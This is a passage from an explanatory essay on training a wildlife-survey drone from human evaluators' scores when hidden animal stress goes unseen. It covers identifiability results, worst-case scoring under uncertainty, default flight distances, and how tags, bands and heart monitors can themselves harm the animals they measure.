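| Calm herd | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Herd with raised heads | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Calm herd, shown with heart-rate data | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

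From the first two clips, the program can work out that a point of information is worth 1 and a point of visible alarm is worth −1, but it can't work out the value of hidden stress. The third clip lets it work out that a point of hidden stress is also worth −1.

Lang and Forré prove more generally that the program can recover the true objective if the real features of every possible flight can be written as a weighted sum of the features that evaluators perceived in some set of clips. No combination of the first two clips contains any hidden stress, so those clips alone don't meet the condition for any flight that causes hidden stress.

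Prior knowledge can replace a clip. The first two clips are enough if the biologist is willing to assume that a point of hidden stress is exactly as bad as a point of visible alarm. But this is a value judgement that not everyone would share. A biologist studying grazing may care much less about a racing heart than about a raised head, while someone concerned with welfare may not.

The engineer therefore has to know which features matter, how strongly each is present in every training flight, and what the evaluator perceived. Errors about what the evaluator perceived can distort the result. If the evaluator suspected 3 points of stress in the first clip and scored it 7, a program set to assume that the evaluator suspected none would calculate that each point of information was worth only 0.7.

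Lang and Forré relax the requirement to know the evaluator's beliefs exactly. A broader model is enough if it can represent everything the true model can and the clips still leave no ambiguity, though a model with more features usually needs more clips. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a foundation model, a large network trained on very varied data, but call the proposal preliminary. Even a perfect model of the evaluator would not replace heart monitors, because it would not show which motionless birds are stressed.

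### Counting uncertainty against the drone

When nobody has measured hidden stress, evaluators can score a flight by the worst disturbance that is reasonably plausible. In the earlier example, the close flight yielded 10 points of information and the distant one 6. Suppose studies of similar animals suggest subtracting between 0 and 12 points for hidden stress from the close flight, and between 0 and 2 from the distant one. At the low end of each range, the close flight scores 10 and the distant one 6. At the high end, they score −2 and 4, so a cautious evaluator chooses the distant flight. Like equivalence testing, this gives anyone who wants to fly closer a reason to collect better data.

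The method needs a believable upper limit on the harm a flight could do. Without data, almost any amount of harm is possible and the drone would never fly. But grounding the drone is not always the cautious choice, because a team the biologist sends in on foot instead may alarm more animals. Evaluators should judge the alternative by its own worst plausible case.

Caution can also bias the data. The plausible harm to a well-studied species falls within a narrow range, so a drone that avoids uncertainty will spend more of its time filming animals that biologists already understand. Setting aside some flights for poorly known species, at long distances and with monitors where possible, would partly correct this.

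Evaluators should be free to answer "cannot tell", and engineers then have to decide how to handle it. If they drop those clips from the training data, the system has to estimate their value from the remaining clips, and it may well treat a motionless bird as a calm one. Giving the answer a fixed score also fails, for the same reason that no score for calm clips worked in the frozen-bird example.

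It seems better to use this answer to restrict the drone than to include it in the reward. Until someone has measured how the species reacts, the drone would have to keep to a default distance, regardless of what its training rewarded. Ditmer and colleagues recommend collecting data at a sensor's "maximum useful distance", which is a good default because an engineer can work it out from the camera alone. The animals may still be disturbed at that distance, but the drone would fly no closer than the footage requires.

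Other defaults are harder to apply to every species. Ditmer and colleagues also recommend fixed-wing drones where possible because they are quieter. But the eider paper describes them as noisier than multirotor drones and adds that their outline may look like a bird of prey. A fixed-wing drone might therefore be the cautious choice for observing bears but wrong for a seabird colony.

### Instruments that disturb

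Most of these remedies depend at some point on physiological data, and the instruments that collect them can also disturb animals. The best-known warning comes from the metal or plastic bands that biologists fixed to penguins' flippers to recognise them from a distance. Saraux, Le Bohec and colleagues followed king penguins for ten years (*Reliability of flipper-banded penguins as indicators of climate change*, 2011) and found that banded birds produced 39 per cent fewer chicks than unbanded ones and had a 16 per cent lower survival rate.

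Biologists had continued large banding schemes partly because some one-year studies had found no harm. The bands also distorted the data from banded penguins that researchers were using to judge how climate change affects the Southern Ocean, since a colony could appear to be declining partly because of the bands.

Many biologists limit a tag's weight to 3 or 5 per cent of the animal's body weight. Like a minimum height for drones, the limit is popular because anyone can check it. Critics object that weight is a poor proxy for the burden because it leaves out drag, the position of the tag and the extra force when a running animal jerks its neck. A 3 per cent limit would have permitted flipper bands, which weigh far less than the 360 grams it allows for a 12-kilogram penguin. Larger birds also tend to have less spare power for their weight in flight, so the same percentage may burden them more.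 A weight limit can still rule out the worst tags, but a tag that meets it may be harmful.

The evidence is more encouraging for implanted heart monitors. Ditmer's team has put hundreds of them in wild black bears and, in yearly checks, found no difference from other bears in body condition or reproduction. That does not prove there is no difference, and because bears heal unusually well, the result may not apply to other animals.

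This could, in principle, lead to an endless regress, in which every instrument needs another to check it. Even the penguin study needed a way to recognise birds without bands, and that method could have had its own effects. But a biologist can stop once the remaining error is too small to change the decision. For example, the wild bears' monitors were in place before, during and after each drone flight, so if the monitors' effect on heart rate was constant, it could not explain a rise during the flight.

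A more serious concern for calibration is that the instrument might change how the animal reacts to the drone. A bear that people have caught and anaesthetised may be more afraid of a strange noise than other bears. Biologists can check this by flying over animals with and without monitors and comparing their visible reactions. If the reactions are similar, the heart data are probably a fair guide to both groups, though the two groups could still differ in ways that aren't visible.

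The number of animals that carry an instrument also matters. Banding schemes were routine monitoring, so they harmed every bird that supplied data, year after year. A calibration study can monitor a few animals for a limited time and apply the results to thousands of flights over other animals. But the sample can't be too small, because hundreds of flights over the same four bears would still leave the biologist unsure about other bears. The biologist would also have to repeat the study when the drone's policy changes or the animals become habituated.

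Instruments that need no handling would make this easier. The eider researchers used microphones in plastic eggs, and Monash University's *Closing the air gap* reports that researchers now use drones to measure vital signs such as heart rate and temperature. TerraDaily describes a test on 14 captive dolphins in which a drone's heat-sensing camera reliably measured breathing rate and surface temperature, working best from 10 to 15 metres directly overhead. That is closer than the typical bear flight. A drone could show whether a dolphin's breathing changes as it comes nearer, but another instrument would have to measure the baseline with no drone present.

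A review in *Science* also recommends combining drone images with physiological measurements, but to judge an animal's health, not whether the drone disturbs it. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Drones offer a new view of wildlife health* (2026) announced the review in November, and ECOnews' *Drones can photograph a seal or a whale without touching it* (2026) says it draws on more than a decade of research on Weddell seals. Drone photographs can show a seal's length, width and volume but cannot reliably distinguish fat from lean tissue, so two seals of the same size may be in very different condition.

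The review therefore supports a narrower point, that a picture may leave out the quantity a biologist needs and that measurements on the animals can supply it. It is not evidence about how often drones disturb seals. Teams that already handle seals to measure their fat could fit some with heart monitors at the same time and learn about disturbance from the same flights.
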